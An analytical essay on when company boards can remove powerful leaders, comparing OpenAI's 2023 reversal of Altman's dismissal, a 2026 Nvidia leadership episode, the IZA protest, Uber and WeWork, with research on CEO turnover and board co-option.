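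The employees who signed the petition on Monday also knew little about the jobs on offer. That day, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly promised to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers who joined his company. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, made a similar promise to OpenAI's staff only on Tuesday, mentioning that he had seen their petition, according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*. Microsoft's public promise on pay therefore cannot explain the 747 signatures, though it did make the threat to resign more credible during the last day of negotiations.

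Yet signatures can make resignations more likely, even though signing is much easier than resigning. In the coordination game, employees need to know how many others will leave, and a letter with 700 names gives them a good idea. An employee who would never have resigned alone can sign, see the list grow and conclude that OpenAI may soon be empty. The letter may also have put pressure on the last few to sign, because once nearly everyone had done so, a missing name would have been conspicuous, particularly if Altman came back. Sutskever, for one, came under increasing pressure from colleagues over the weekend to change sides.

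Very few people resigned. Altman told the staff after his return that "we didn't lose a single employee", and he thanked three researchers, including Pachocki, for rejoining. The directors therefore never learned how many of the 747 employees who threatened to leave would have done so. Their wish to test the threat was reasonable, but doing so risked leaving them with hardly any company to govern. Even a one-in-three chance of a mass departure might have seemed too high.

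### Why the staff wanted Altman back

Some employees were loyal to Altman. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Brockman testified that they began planning a new company with Altman, so they were not giving up everything, but they took a risk that the later signers did not face.

Altman and Brockman may also have worked to strengthen this loyalty. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Her testimony is only second-hand evidence of what the men said, but it is better evidence that the directors thought they faced a dismissed chief executive who could still contact employees directly.

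Employees also had a financial reason to oppose the dismissal. OpenAI was a private company, so they could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The dismissal halted the sale, and Altman's return allowed it to proceed. The lawyers writing in LegalTech News found it understandable that employees would oppose anything that disrupted such an opportunity, and they thought this put Altman's power at its peak. Thrive also led the investors' efforts to bring him back.

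The sale may help to explain why the staff demanded Altman's return instead of taking jobs at Microsoft, where they would have had no buyer for their OpenAI shares. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost $25 billion, which suggests that it expected to compensate them for much of this loss, but the employees could not count on that when they signed. The evidence about money is circumstantial, because it shows that the staff stood to gain from Altman's return but not that they signed for that reason. Sutskever also had a financial stake in the company, yet he voted for the dismissal.

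The evidence for fear of collapse as a motive is more direct, because some of the people involved have described their own reasons. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she nevertheless wanted him to remain chief executive, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". By the time of the trial she had left to found her own AI company, so she had no obvious motive to flatter him.

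Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, also signed because she feared that the company would fall apart. The Mendocino Voice reports that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Two accounts are too few to generalize to all 747 signers, but they show that some wanted to save the company more than they wanted to vindicate Altman.

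The directors seem to have made this fear worse. According to the staff letter, they told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with" its mission. This is a defensible position for a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, since closing the company might be right if it became dangerous. But employees who heard it had to conclude that the board might not back down to save their jobs, and that they had better find new ones before their colleagues did. In the coordination game, fear of collapse is the belief that x will be high, and employees who act on that belief make x high.

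Finally, the board did not explain its decision. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Nadella testified that he never got "a specific answer", according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was ‘amateur city’*, and could only guess at jealousies or poor communication. Over the weekend, the company told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with its financial, business, safety or security practices, which ruled out most of the reasons that might have persuaded them. It blamed a breakdown in communications. In Simon's terms, replacing a popular chief executive was well outside the staff's zone of acceptance, so they wanted to judge the merits for themselves, but the board gave them almost no information with which to do so.

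### A similar revolt in Bonn

In the same month, people who had no shares to sell threatened to leave a German research institute. The IZA Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn depended on money from the Deutsche Post Foundation. On 10 November 2023, IZA (2023) announced that the foundation would merge it with a sister institute, briq. IZA's head, Simon Jäger, would leave by the end of the year, and Armin Falk, the head of briq, would take over on 1 January.

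Four days later, economists published an open letter against the appointment. According to Times Higher Education's *Economist quits German research institute after academics protest* (2023), 678 people eventually signed it, including Claudia Goldin, who had just won the Nobel Prize. They said they would give up their IZA fellowships and affiliations unless the foundation reversed its decision. The signers referred to allegations of sexual misconduct and abuse of power against Falk, which an independent investigation had not confirmed. The University of Bonn, where he was a professor, considered him fully exonerated. The signers took no position on whether the allegations were true, but they criticised briq's initial response and called the appointment insensitive. On 20 November, the day of the OpenAI letter, the foundation announced that Falk had asked to withdraw, and agreed "with regret"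 (Bloomberg, 2023).

Economist Writing Every Day's *OpenAI, IZA, and The Limits of Formal Power* points out the parallel and an important difference. Almost everyone at OpenAI signed, whereas the IZA signers were outside researchers and a minority of a network of more than 2,000. A minority was enough because the network was what made IZA special. IZA had only a few dozen employees, so losing a third of its affiliates would have badly damaged its standing. The signers' threat to leave was also credible because they would keep their jobs at universities and other research institutions and would lose little by leaving, which means that r was nearly as large as s in the model.

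A threat to quit can therefore work without any share sale, though the sale may still have mattered at OpenAI. The economists also had an easier task, because they only had to stop an appointment before it took effect, while OpenAI's staff had to bring back a chief executive after the board had already named two replacements.

In both cases the protest spread very fast. Economist Writing Every Day points out that organisers could email everyone a shared document to sign, without a union or a strike ballot. A board may now have only a day or two to establish a new leader before the opposition organises.

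### Did the board simply do it badly?

Many observers have a simpler explanation, that the directors bungled the dismissal. In *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, MacLellan (2023) collected criticisms from governance experts. The board had kept its chairman out of the decision, left its largest investors uninformed, and announced the news on a Friday afternoon, which gave employees no time to talk it through with anyone. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, thought the directors might have been right to dismiss Altman but undermined their own goals by doing it poorly. The lawyers in LegalTech News add that the board had no communication plan, which let Altman and his associates tell the story on social media. Nadella described the whole affair to the court as "amateur city" and thought a director should have called him beforehand.

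WilmerHale's review supports much of this. According to OpenAI's published summary, the directors acted within their broad discretion and did not expect to destabilise the company. But they hurried, gave key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not require his removal. The firm was working for the board that had replaced the old one, so its criticisms may call for some caution. However, it accepted that the old board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons, which would be unlikely if the review were a whitewash.

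The board's choice of successor was perhaps its worst mistake. Murati, the interim chief executive, knew about the job the night before, but the board had not made sure that she agreed with the dismissal. Within two days she was working to bring back her predecessor, and her own replacement was soon threatening to resign. If the board had chosen a successor who openly supported the dismissal and had the staff's trust, many employees might have waited to see how things turned out, and that alone could have kept departures below the tipping point.

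The directors had reasons to keep their plans secret, most of them related to Altman's position. They had only four of the six votes, so Altman could have prevented his dismissal by winning over one of them, and they believed he was very good at explaining things away. Sutskever had sent his 52-page memo about Altman only to the independent directors. He reversed his position three days after the dismissal, which suggests that the majority was as fragile as the directors may have feared.

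To prepare properly, the board would have had to tell more people. The directors would have needed to sound out senior executives, reassure Microsoft, speak to Thrive about the share sale and interview candidates for the job. Many of these people were close to Altman, and any of them could have warned him. If ten people each have a 90% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten keep it is about 35%. Altman's connections increased the number of people the board needed on its side before it acted, and also made it riskier to approach them.

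This defence works only up to noon on Friday, when Altman learned that he had lost his job. After that the directors could no longer surprise him, yet they still did not give Murati, Nadella or Shear a convincing explanation. They may have wanted to protect the executives who had complained about him, or feared a lawsuit. Whatever the reason, they stayed silent while employees were deciding whom to believe.

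An explanation might not have saved the board. Murati and Sutskever knew more than almost anyone about the case against Altman, since much of it came from them, yet both still signed the employees' letter. By then they objected that the company was about to collapse, and no account of Altman's past behaviour could have changed that. Employees who knew less might have been easier to persuade. A full explanation would have had the best chance on Friday, before Microsoft made its offer, because at that point a much larger share of the staff would have had to leave before the rest wanted to follow.

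## Nvidia in November 2026: markets and a president as allies

Three years after the defeat of OpenAI's board, something similar happened at Nvidia, which supplies over 80% of the world's AI chips and has an ordinary board. OpenAI's unusual nonprofit structure therefore may not fully explain its board's defeat. Nvidia's shareholders voted on ten directors in June 2026, according to the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026). Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company and had run it for 33 years, had no supervoting shares, which carry more than one vote each and protect many other founders. In *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance*, Henriques and two colleagues at Yale (2026) point out that Nvidia has a single class of shares and already had an independent lead director.

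### From resignation to return in eleven days

On 8 November 2026, Nvidia's board opened an investigation by independent directors and declared its confidence in Huang. This followed press reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone American officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes the claim about those ties. No public evidence has shown that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, according to Hanson in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*.

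On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, but gave no reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. When the market opened, the shares fell 14% according to the Associated Press and 12% according to NBC News, both cited in Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). Patel (2026), in *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job*, says they fell as much as 16%. By midday the shares had recovered to about 4% below the previous day's close.

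On 17 November, Huang apologised publicly and said he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. Hours later, Jones opened a call with investors by saying that the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", as Hanson reports. The shares rose 4.5% in after-hours trading, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026). But Nvidia had just forecast higher sales than Wall Street expected, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the refusal.

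President Donald Trump changed his position several times. On the day the company announced the resignation, he wrote that only Tim Cook of Apple could replace Huang. By 16 November he "would not mind" Huang's reinstatement. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that on Sunday 22 November Trump posted that he hoped Nvidia would bring Huang back, because it would be best for the company and the country. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him that day, and Nvidia announced the decision on Monday morning. According to Orton, Trump then cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares were up 29% just before the market opened and about 34% at midday.

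### How a share price puts pressure on a board

The threat to OpenAI's board depended on whether hundreds of people would leave, whereas Nvidia's shareholders did not have to threaten anything. If investors believe that a leader is indispensable, the share price falls as soon as the leader goes, and all shareholders lose money at once. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia was worth roughly $3.8 trillion on 17 November, so each 1% fall in the share price cost shareholders about $38 billion.

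This mechanism works as long as investors believe the leader is indispensable, even if he isn't. An investor who thinks Huang is replaceable may still sell if he expects others to panic. The directors may think the market is wrong, but they cannot prove it for years, and the shareholders who elect them can see their losses immediately.

The price movements show how much investors cared about Huang, but they are a poor measure of what he was worth. Suppose Nvidia is worth V₁ with him and V₀ without him, and investors put the probability of his return at p. The share price before the announcement should then reflect a value of

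V₀ + p(V₁ − V₀)

and it should rise to V₁ when he returns. On 17 November, the prediction market Kalshi gave Huang a 9% chance of becoming the next chief executive. With p at 0.09, a rise of 30% means that Nvidia was worth 34% more with Huang than without him. If investors had raised p to 0.5 by the weekend, the same rise would imply 86%, which is hard to believe of any executive.

Some of the rise therefore probably had other causes. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply the week before, along with those of other AI companies, and part of the rise may have been a recovery from that fall. The return also ended the uncertainty about who would run the company and showed that the president supported it. His support alone might well make a company that depends on export licences worth more.

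Henriques argued on 17 November that Nvidia's excellent results proved it did not need Huang. But the record quarter ended on 25 October, while he was still in charge, so it is better evidence of the company he left behind than of how his successor would do. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, made a more modest case to Reuters, saying he expected no near-term effect because the executives under Huang were capable and had worked with him for years.

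### Succession planning as a source of power

A board can reduce the cost of losing a leader by preparing a successor. At Nvidia's valuation on 17 November, dismissal would cost shareholders about $190 billion if investors thought the company would be worth 5% less under the successor, and $950 billion if they thought it would be worth 25% less. Patel, whose organisation works with union-sponsored pension funds, considers succession planning a core obligation of any board and thinks Nvidia's directors neglected it.

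The public evidence mostly supports her. The directors had an interim chief executive ready, but they had to hire a search firm to find a permanent one. Kalshi traders gave the favourite, Rene Haas, a former Nvidia executive who ran another chip company, Arm, a 25% chance of getting the job, and the leading internal candidate, Ian Buck, 17%. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chair, said publicly that if the board did not bring Huang back it should not hire an outsider, because Nvidia was "too complicated". A confidential succession plan may have existed, but it would have done little to calm investors who had never heard of it when the chief executive left.

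Chief executives have little reason to solve this problem for the board, because a deputy who knows the customers, the technology and the officials in Washington makes a chief executive easier to replace. A leader can become indispensable without plotting to, if he keeps the most important relationships to himself and nobody makes him share them. According to AsiaOne, Huang had controlled Nvidia's chip plans, customer deals and Washington ties for three decades. Directors can insist that other executives take on some of this work, but they have to do so while relations are good. If there is an obvious heir, though, disappointed rivals may leave and the heir may become impatient.

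### A government without a seat on the board

Huang's contacts in Washington were part of his practical power. In *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that he had found time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and for a private dinner with Republican senators, but not for a public hearing. Warren is a Democrat and a critic of the company, but her complaint shows the kind of access that an interim chief executive would have had to build. After Huang resigned, one of his allies told the Financial Times that they were rallying technology leaders to press the board and seek the White House's support. Elon Musk said he had signed a petition for Huang's reinstatement.

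The president has no vote at Nvidia, but his administration decides where the company may sell its best products. Licensed sales to China made up only $2.4 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue that quarter, or about 2%, so licences for China alone gave Washington limited leverage. Rules for other countries could matter far more, and by 17 November the government had tightened licensing for shipments to Southeast Asia and to overseas data centres serving Chinese firms. Nolan adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had opened a civil investigation into Nvidia's disclosures. Directors in this position can see that annoying the president could be expensive even if nobody threatens them, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

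But the president's wishes were not enough by themselves. The board did not hire Cook, and it ruled out Huang's return the day after Trump said he would not mind it. It changed course only after a bad week for the shares and a much stronger appeal from the president. The two came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered more.

### Did the board give in or change its mind?

The board gave different reasons for keeping Huang out and letting him back in. On 17 November, Jones said that Huang had resigned over personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. On 23 November, the board said it was satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead" and, after input from senior levels of the US government, confident that his return posed no national security risk. Kahl (2026), in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*, objects that Jones had never described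 Huang as a security risk. The board did not explain why the conduct no longer ruled him out.

Kahl's objection is strong but not decisive. The board's investigation began with the security question, so the directors had good reason to want an answer before they considered Huang's return. Candour is also partly a matter of conduct, if part of the problem was that Huang had not told the board things it needed to know. The directors say they held several discussions and meetings with him, and these may have changed their minds. Jones had also stated only what the board intended, and had not promised that it would never reconsider.

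When the pressure comes from shareholders, it is also hard to tell whether directors are learning or yielding. Directors who see the market fall learn something about what their decision costs, and they have a duty to take that cost seriously. Pressure from the president was different because the board could not easily check the information behind it. Only the government could say what its intelligence agencies knew, so the directors had to rely on its assurance, much as the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model relies on its chief executive. The assurance may have been accurate, but the head of that government was campaigning for Huang's return.

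Trump said he had "convinced" the board, but this is weak evidence that he influenced it, because he had good reason to take credit for a popular decision. Moments before the announcement, he told a reporter that Huang was "back where he should be". Somebody had evidently told him about the decision, but the board had asked his administration for advice and might have informed him out of courtesy.

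The claim that the board had no choice should also be treated with caution. On 15 November, Dan Ives, a financial analyst and prominent Nvidia enthusiast, saw "no chance" of Huang's return despite pressure from major shareholders. Eight days later he said the board "knew it had no choice". If the pressure had been obviously irresistible, someone so close to the market should have recognised that earlier.

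The dates of the board's meetings would be better evidence. If the directors had already questioned Huang and heard from the government by 17 November, new information can hardly explain what they did five days later. If they did both after that date, the board's account is more plausible. Records of the talks with officials would show whether the officials supplied facts or only expressed a preference, and whether export licences came up. A shareholder lawsuit could make such records public, as Musk's lawsuit did at OpenAI.

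### The unfinished inquiry

The independent directors' investigation may also help, but only indirectly, because it covers Huang and the company, not the board's motives. A finding in his favour would not prove that the directors had good grounds on 22 November. A serious finding against him would test whether they could remove him again after a presidential campaign and a huge rise in the share price. Kahl quotes the Columbia law professor Eric Talley, who told the New York Times that the board had chosen to "roll the dice" by reinstating Huang before the results were known.

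The inquiry's early results led Nvidia to tell the SEC on 4 December, eleven days after the board had vouched for Huang's candour, that its quarterly report would be late. In the notice, Nvidia blamed senior managers for failing to set an appropriate tone and to report relationships as company policy required, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Reports to the company's hotline had also failed to reach the right people, according to Second Order by TKN's *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that investors could no longer rely on the auditor's opinion of Nvidia's internal controls. However, Nvidia had found no resulting errors in its published accounts, according to Open Magazine's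 *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses*.

The notice makes it harder to believe that the conduct was a private matter that an apology could settle. It also suggests that the investigators took their job seriously, since Nvidia published embarrassing findings while Huang was back in charge.

### What the board kept

Huang returned to a somewhat different company. Jones stayed on as chair, a post that did not exist before the resignation, although he has been a director since 1993. On 17 November, Nvidia had also created a board committee on national security and export controls, with its own outside experts. The company's security and trade compliance teams report directly to this committee, and to the chief executive on daily operations. Its chair, Suzanne Nora Johnson, joined the board only in July 2026, so she has not served with Huang for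 long. The company also began looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to another board committee.

These changes mainly address the information problem. A compliance officer who reports to directors can tell them about a hotline complaint even if the chief executive doesn't want them to know. But better information would not stop the shares from falling if the board dismissed Huang again, and the announcement of his return included no succession plan.

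### What an ordinary board adds to the OpenAI case

A nonprofit parent cannot be the whole explanation for reversals like OpenAI's, because Nvidia did not have one. Incompetence is also a less convincing explanation, because Nvidia's directors acted unanimously, hired outside lawyers before Huang left, and chose an interim chief executive who stood by the transition and told investors, "We've got this." However, both boards explained too little at first. OpenAI's gave only a vague reason for dismissing Altman, and Nvidia's gave no reason for Huang's departure until 17 November. The comparison has limits, because Nvidia's board described the departure as a voluntary resignation, whereas OpenAI's openly dismissed Altman.

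An ordinary corporate structure may even make it easier to pressure a board into reversing its decision. OpenAI's directors did not answer to investors and could, in principle, accept a large financial loss for the sake of their mission. Nvidia's directors answer to shareholders who had just watched the share price fall. If the directors reinstated Huang to protect those shareholders, they could argue that they were doing their job, whereas a board required to put safety ahead of profit could not use that defence.

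## How often boards do remove powerful leaders

The reversals at OpenAI and Nvidia became famous because the leaders came back, so they are poor evidence of how boards normally fare. Researchers have studied thousands of departures at listed companies, but first had to work out which were dismissals. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (2022) points out, boards rarely say they fired anyone. On 13 August 2024, for example, Starbucks announced that its chief executive, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down". A day later it told the SEC that it had terminated him "without cause", according to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025).

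### Why dismissals are rare

Boards of the largest American companies dismissed only about 2% of chief executives a year between 1970 and 2006, according to Taylor's *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010). Taylor used press reports to classify the departures. He did not count chief executives who got six months' notice as dismissed, and he thought his figure was probably too low, according to Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011).

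A rate of 2% could mean that boards are timid or that most chief executives are good at their jobs. In Taylor's model, directors learn about a chief executive's ability from profits and other signals, and they dismiss the chief executive when the expected gain from a replacement exceeds the cost of the change. Rarer dismissals imply that directors see a higher cost, so Taylor could estimate that cost from the 2% rate. He found that the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million.

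The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011), which draws on an interview with Taylor, gives a higher estimate of $1.3 billion. Only $300 million was for costs to the company, such as severance pay, the search for a successor and disruption. The other $1 billion was what Taylor calls entrenchment, meaning costs that directors feel but shareholders do not, such as stress or the loss of a business ally. Without entrenchment, the model predicts that boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year.

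A threat by staff to leave would count as a real cost because it hurts the company, while a director's personal loyalty would count as entrenchment. On these figures, entrenchment protected the average chief executive about three times as much as real costs did. Directors may also worry about their own careers. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) describes Swiss research which found that, after a forced departure, shareholders withheld nearly 20% more votes on average from the directors involved at later elections, and that the effect lasted three years.

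Among the larger half of the companies, however, Taylor found almost no entrenchment. He suggested this was because their directors are more visible and care more about their public reputations. His method has a weakness, because it infers the cost of dismissal from boards' inaction. If a chief executive kept directors poorly informed, they might learn more slowly than the model assumes, and their ignorance would look like entrenchment.

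### Departures that only look voluntary

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, found a way to study departures without deciding who was fired. Their main sample covers large and medium-sized American listed companies from 1993 to 2011, with 2,727 departures in 23,399 years of service by chief executives. They reasoned that some chief executives retire or fall ill however well the company is doing. The departure rate at the most successful companies therefore gives an estimate of how many would have left anyway, and any higher rate at less successful companies is due to worse performance. In symbols, where x is the company's share performance compared with its industry:

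P_perf(x) = (P_total(x) − P_other) / (1 − P_other)

P_total is the probability that a chief executive leaves in a given year, P_other is the probability of leaving for reasons unrelated to performance, and P_perf is the probability of leaving because of poor performance. Dividing by 1 − P_other corrects for chief executives who would have left for both reasons in the same year. Each year, 18.7% of chief executives left in the worst-performing tenth of cases, compared with 7.7% in the best-performing tenth. If the 7.7% is used as P_other, then P_perf for the worst-performing tenth is (0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 12%.

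Over the whole sample, poor performance caused 4.4% of chief executives to leave each year, which was 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for a few such departures even at very successful companies, gave 6.4% and 55%. The usual method, which identifies dismissals from press reports, length of notice and age, found only 2.8% a year in nearly the same sample.

Jenter and Lewellen's results also suggest that founders and long-serving chief executives are less safe than commonly believed. By the usual method, the rate of forced departures falls from 4.6% in a chief executive's second year to 1.0% after sixteen years. But that method assumes that most people over 60 retire by choice. The rate of departures caused by poor performance falls much less, from 7.0% to 5.3%. Founders are less likely than other chief executives to be obviously dismissed, but about as likely to leave after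 bad results.

This evidence shows that poor performance often ends chief executives' tenure, but it shows less clearly that boards remove them, since some may have chosen to leave. Even in the worst-performing tenth, more than four in five were still in the job a year later.

### Boards that joined after the chief executive

Directors who join after the chief executive may feel they owe him or her their seats. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) calls such directors co-opted, even if they count as independent under stock exchange rules. In a similar group of American companies from 1996 to 2010, 69% of directors were independent on average, but 47% had joined under the sitting chief executive.

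Coles and his co-authors measured how strongly poor share performance raised a chief executive's chance of being forced out. On their scale, the link was 1.33 for a board with the average share of co-opted directors, 0.48 where about 79% were co-opted, and 0.09 where all of them were. The overall share of independent directors made no significant difference, but independent directors who were on the board before the chief executive took office strengthened the link, so the timing of a director's arrival seems to be what matters.

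Coles and colleagues counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out. Chief executives grow older as they fill the board with new directors, so this rule may miss dismissals by the boards with the most co-opted members. To deal with this, they removed the part of co-option that the chief executive's length of service could explain. The effect remained, although it was only weakly significant in one version of the test.

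Stock exchange rules from 2002 provided another test, because they required companies without a majority of independent directors to appoint more, and these new directors joined under the sitting chief executive. The results were broadly the same, which makes it more likely that co-option itself weakens supervision. The rules were intended to make boards stronger, but they gave some chief executives more co-opted directors. Co-opted directors can still act against the person who chose them, as Eldon Klaassen found at Allegro.

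### The newest figures

Recent counts suggest that boards now force out chief executives more often. Exechange, a commercial research firm, studied 2,705 chief executive departures from the 3,000 largest American listed companies between 2017 and 2025, and judged that about a third were forced. The share rose from 18.7% in 2017 to a record 41.6% in 2024, then slipped to 39.8% in 2025. These are percentages of departures, whereas Taylor's 2% is a percentage of all chief executives. As a percentage of companies, which is closer to Taylor's measure, forced exits rose from 1.6% in 2017 (48 exits) to roughly 4.5% in 2024 (134 exits).

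Exechange scores each departure from 0 to 10 on signs of pressure, such as short notice, a falling share price or the lack of a clear reason. It treats 8 or more as forced, and Narasimhan scored 9. Counts based on company announcements give very different results. Challenger, Gray & Christmas concluded in *May CEO Exits Rise to 140* (2026) that "terminations and board disputes remain rare", but its largest category that month was "stepped down", the phrase Starbucks had used. Gentry et al. (2021) built a free database of departures from 2000 to 2018 partly because researchers had no way to compare one another's classifications.

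American companies announced 1,040 CEO exits of all kinds in the first seven months of 2026, 23% fewer than a year earlier, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July CEO Exits Fall; Rate of New Women CEOs Climb* (2026).

### Two founders who stayed out

Travis Kalanick co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber and ran it until June 2017. That February, Susan Fowler, a former engineer, had published an account of sexual harassment at the company and its managers' failure to act. Uber hired outside lawyers to investigate, fired more than twenty employees and adopted many reforms. On 20 June, a week after Kalanick had begun a leave of absence, five investors with about 40% of the votes demanded his resignation. He resigned that day but kept his seat on the board.

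More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return, but Uber had over 12,000, and no large company had offered to hire them all under him. He kept fighting from his seat on the board. In September he used an old right to fill two empty seats without consulting the other directors. They responded by agreeing to abolish supervoting shares as part of an investment by the Japanese company SoftBank. Kalanick sold his shares and left the board at the end of 2019.

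Adam Neumann had a stronger legal position at WeWork, an office-rental company he had co-founded. His supervoting shares gave him a majority of the votes, so he could have replaced the directors. In August 2019 WeWork published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, which revealed heavy losses and deals between Neumann and the company, including leases on buildings he partly owned. Investors who had valued WeWork at $47 billion in January doubted it was worth half as much. The company postponed the listing and so lost access to a $6 billion loan that depended on the sale of shares.

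SoftBank, WeWork's largest investor, turned against Neumann, and on 24 September he stepped down as chief executive and gave up his majority of the votes. By October WeWork was weeks from running out of cash. SoftBank rescued it and took control, and Neumann left the board. His exit terms gave him the right to sell up to $970 million of shares and a $185 million consulting fee, although a later legal dispute reduced what he received. In 2024 he tried to buy WeWork out of bankruptcy and failed.

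| | Kalanick, 2017 | Neumann, 2019 | Altman, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main investors | Wanted him out | Wanted him out | Wanted him back |
| Staff | Under a tenth petitioned for his return | No mass campaign | 97% signed a letter for his return |
| Public reason | Harassment scandal and investigation | Losses and conflicts of interest in the prospectus | A lack of candour, without details |
| Founder's votes | Supervoting shares, but no majority alone | Majority until he stepped down | None over the nonprofit's board |

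Voting control is a poor guide to these outcomes. Altman regained his job despite having no votes as a shareholder, and Neumann lost his even though he had the most votes. Neumann could have dismissed his directors, but their replacements would have faced the same shortage of cash. His votes did help him negotiate a generous exit.

In both cases, the directors had formal authority, but investors supplied the practical power. Kalanick resigned because investors told him to, before the board had voted to dismiss him, and Neumann went along with his own removal.

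### Was OpenAI's board powerless?

In the comments on the online forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), a user named Larks thought it fair to call OpenAI's board effectively powerless to remove Altman. Another commenter, Cullen, replied that the board's power was real but politically constrained, and that the dismissal could have worked in many similar situations. As evidence, he noted that for days prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had put the chance of Altman's quick return well below 90%, and often below 50%.

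The prices swung widely. On the betting site Polymarket, the probability of Altman's return rose from 10% to 55% in one day, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023) reported that the market was small, with a little over $275,000 in bets.

The reply to Cullen was that these odds reflected what traders did not know. Facts hidden from them, such as the strength of Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, might have meant that the board would lose in every similar situation. This objection is sound, because traders can give the same odds for different reasons. Suppose one trader thinks the staff are equally likely to be loyal to Altman, in which case he will certainly return, or indifferent, in which case he certainly won't. A second trader knows how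 the staff feel but thinks the result depends on one wavering director, who is equally likely to go either way. Both put the chance of a return at 50%, but only the second believes that the board could have won with the same staff and the same investors.

The timing of the swing also supports the objection. The price was 10% around the time Shear was appointed, and it rose to 55% after the staff published their letter. Traders had probably learned something about employees' loyalty that many employees already knew.

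Cullen's conclusion may still be right, since a board with a better plan might have faced a smaller revolt. But that argument depends on evidence about why people signed the letter, and the betting odds add almost nothing to it.

The two sides also disagreed about the word "powerless". Cullen compared the board to an American president, who has real power even though Congress can override a veto. His opponent answered that a president is effectively powerless to veto anything when opponents hold a disciplined supermajority in Congress. Cullen accepted that a board may be powerless to get a particular result in a particular situation, but thought this very different from having no power. For someone designing an oversight body, though, power in a particular situation, such as a dispute over safety, may be what matters.

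### Which cases go missing

Famous cases make boards look weaker than they are, because a reinstated chief executive is in the news for weeks and a quiet retirement is not. Statistics on dismissals can have the opposite effect, because directors who expect to lose may never try, and those cases aren't counted. Suppose 100 boards want to replace their leaders. Forty see no chance of success and do nothing. The other sixty dismiss their leaders, but three of those leaders come back. Of the 100 boards, 57 got what they wanted, but a researcher who studies only the sixty dismissals will find a 95% success rate, and newspaper readers may remember only the three failures.

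The forty leaders who were too strong to challenge are hard to identify in real data because they look the same as chief executives whom the board was happy to keep. Coles and colleagues' main test compares each company with itself over time, so it leaves out companies that had no forced departure during the period. This is a reasonable way to study when boards act, but it excludes any company whose leader was too strong to remove throughout.

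Reversals can also be missing from the data. Jenter and Lewellen recorded a departure when the chief executive named in an annual database changed, so a leader who was gone for five or eleven days would probably not be counted. Their sample also consists of listed companies, whereas OpenAI, Uber and WeWork were all private when their leaders lost their posts. The high rate of lasting departures is therefore good evidence that boards often get their way when they act, but it does not measure how many boards never dared to act.

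### When the board's decision tends to hold

Boards are most likely to succeed in removing a powerful leader when the people whose money the company needs support the decision, or at least accept it. This is clearest when the company is short of cash, as WeWork was. Shareholder pressure seems to help more generally, since Jenter and Lewellen found large increases in performance-related CEO departures around campaigns by activist investors and share sales by big institutions.

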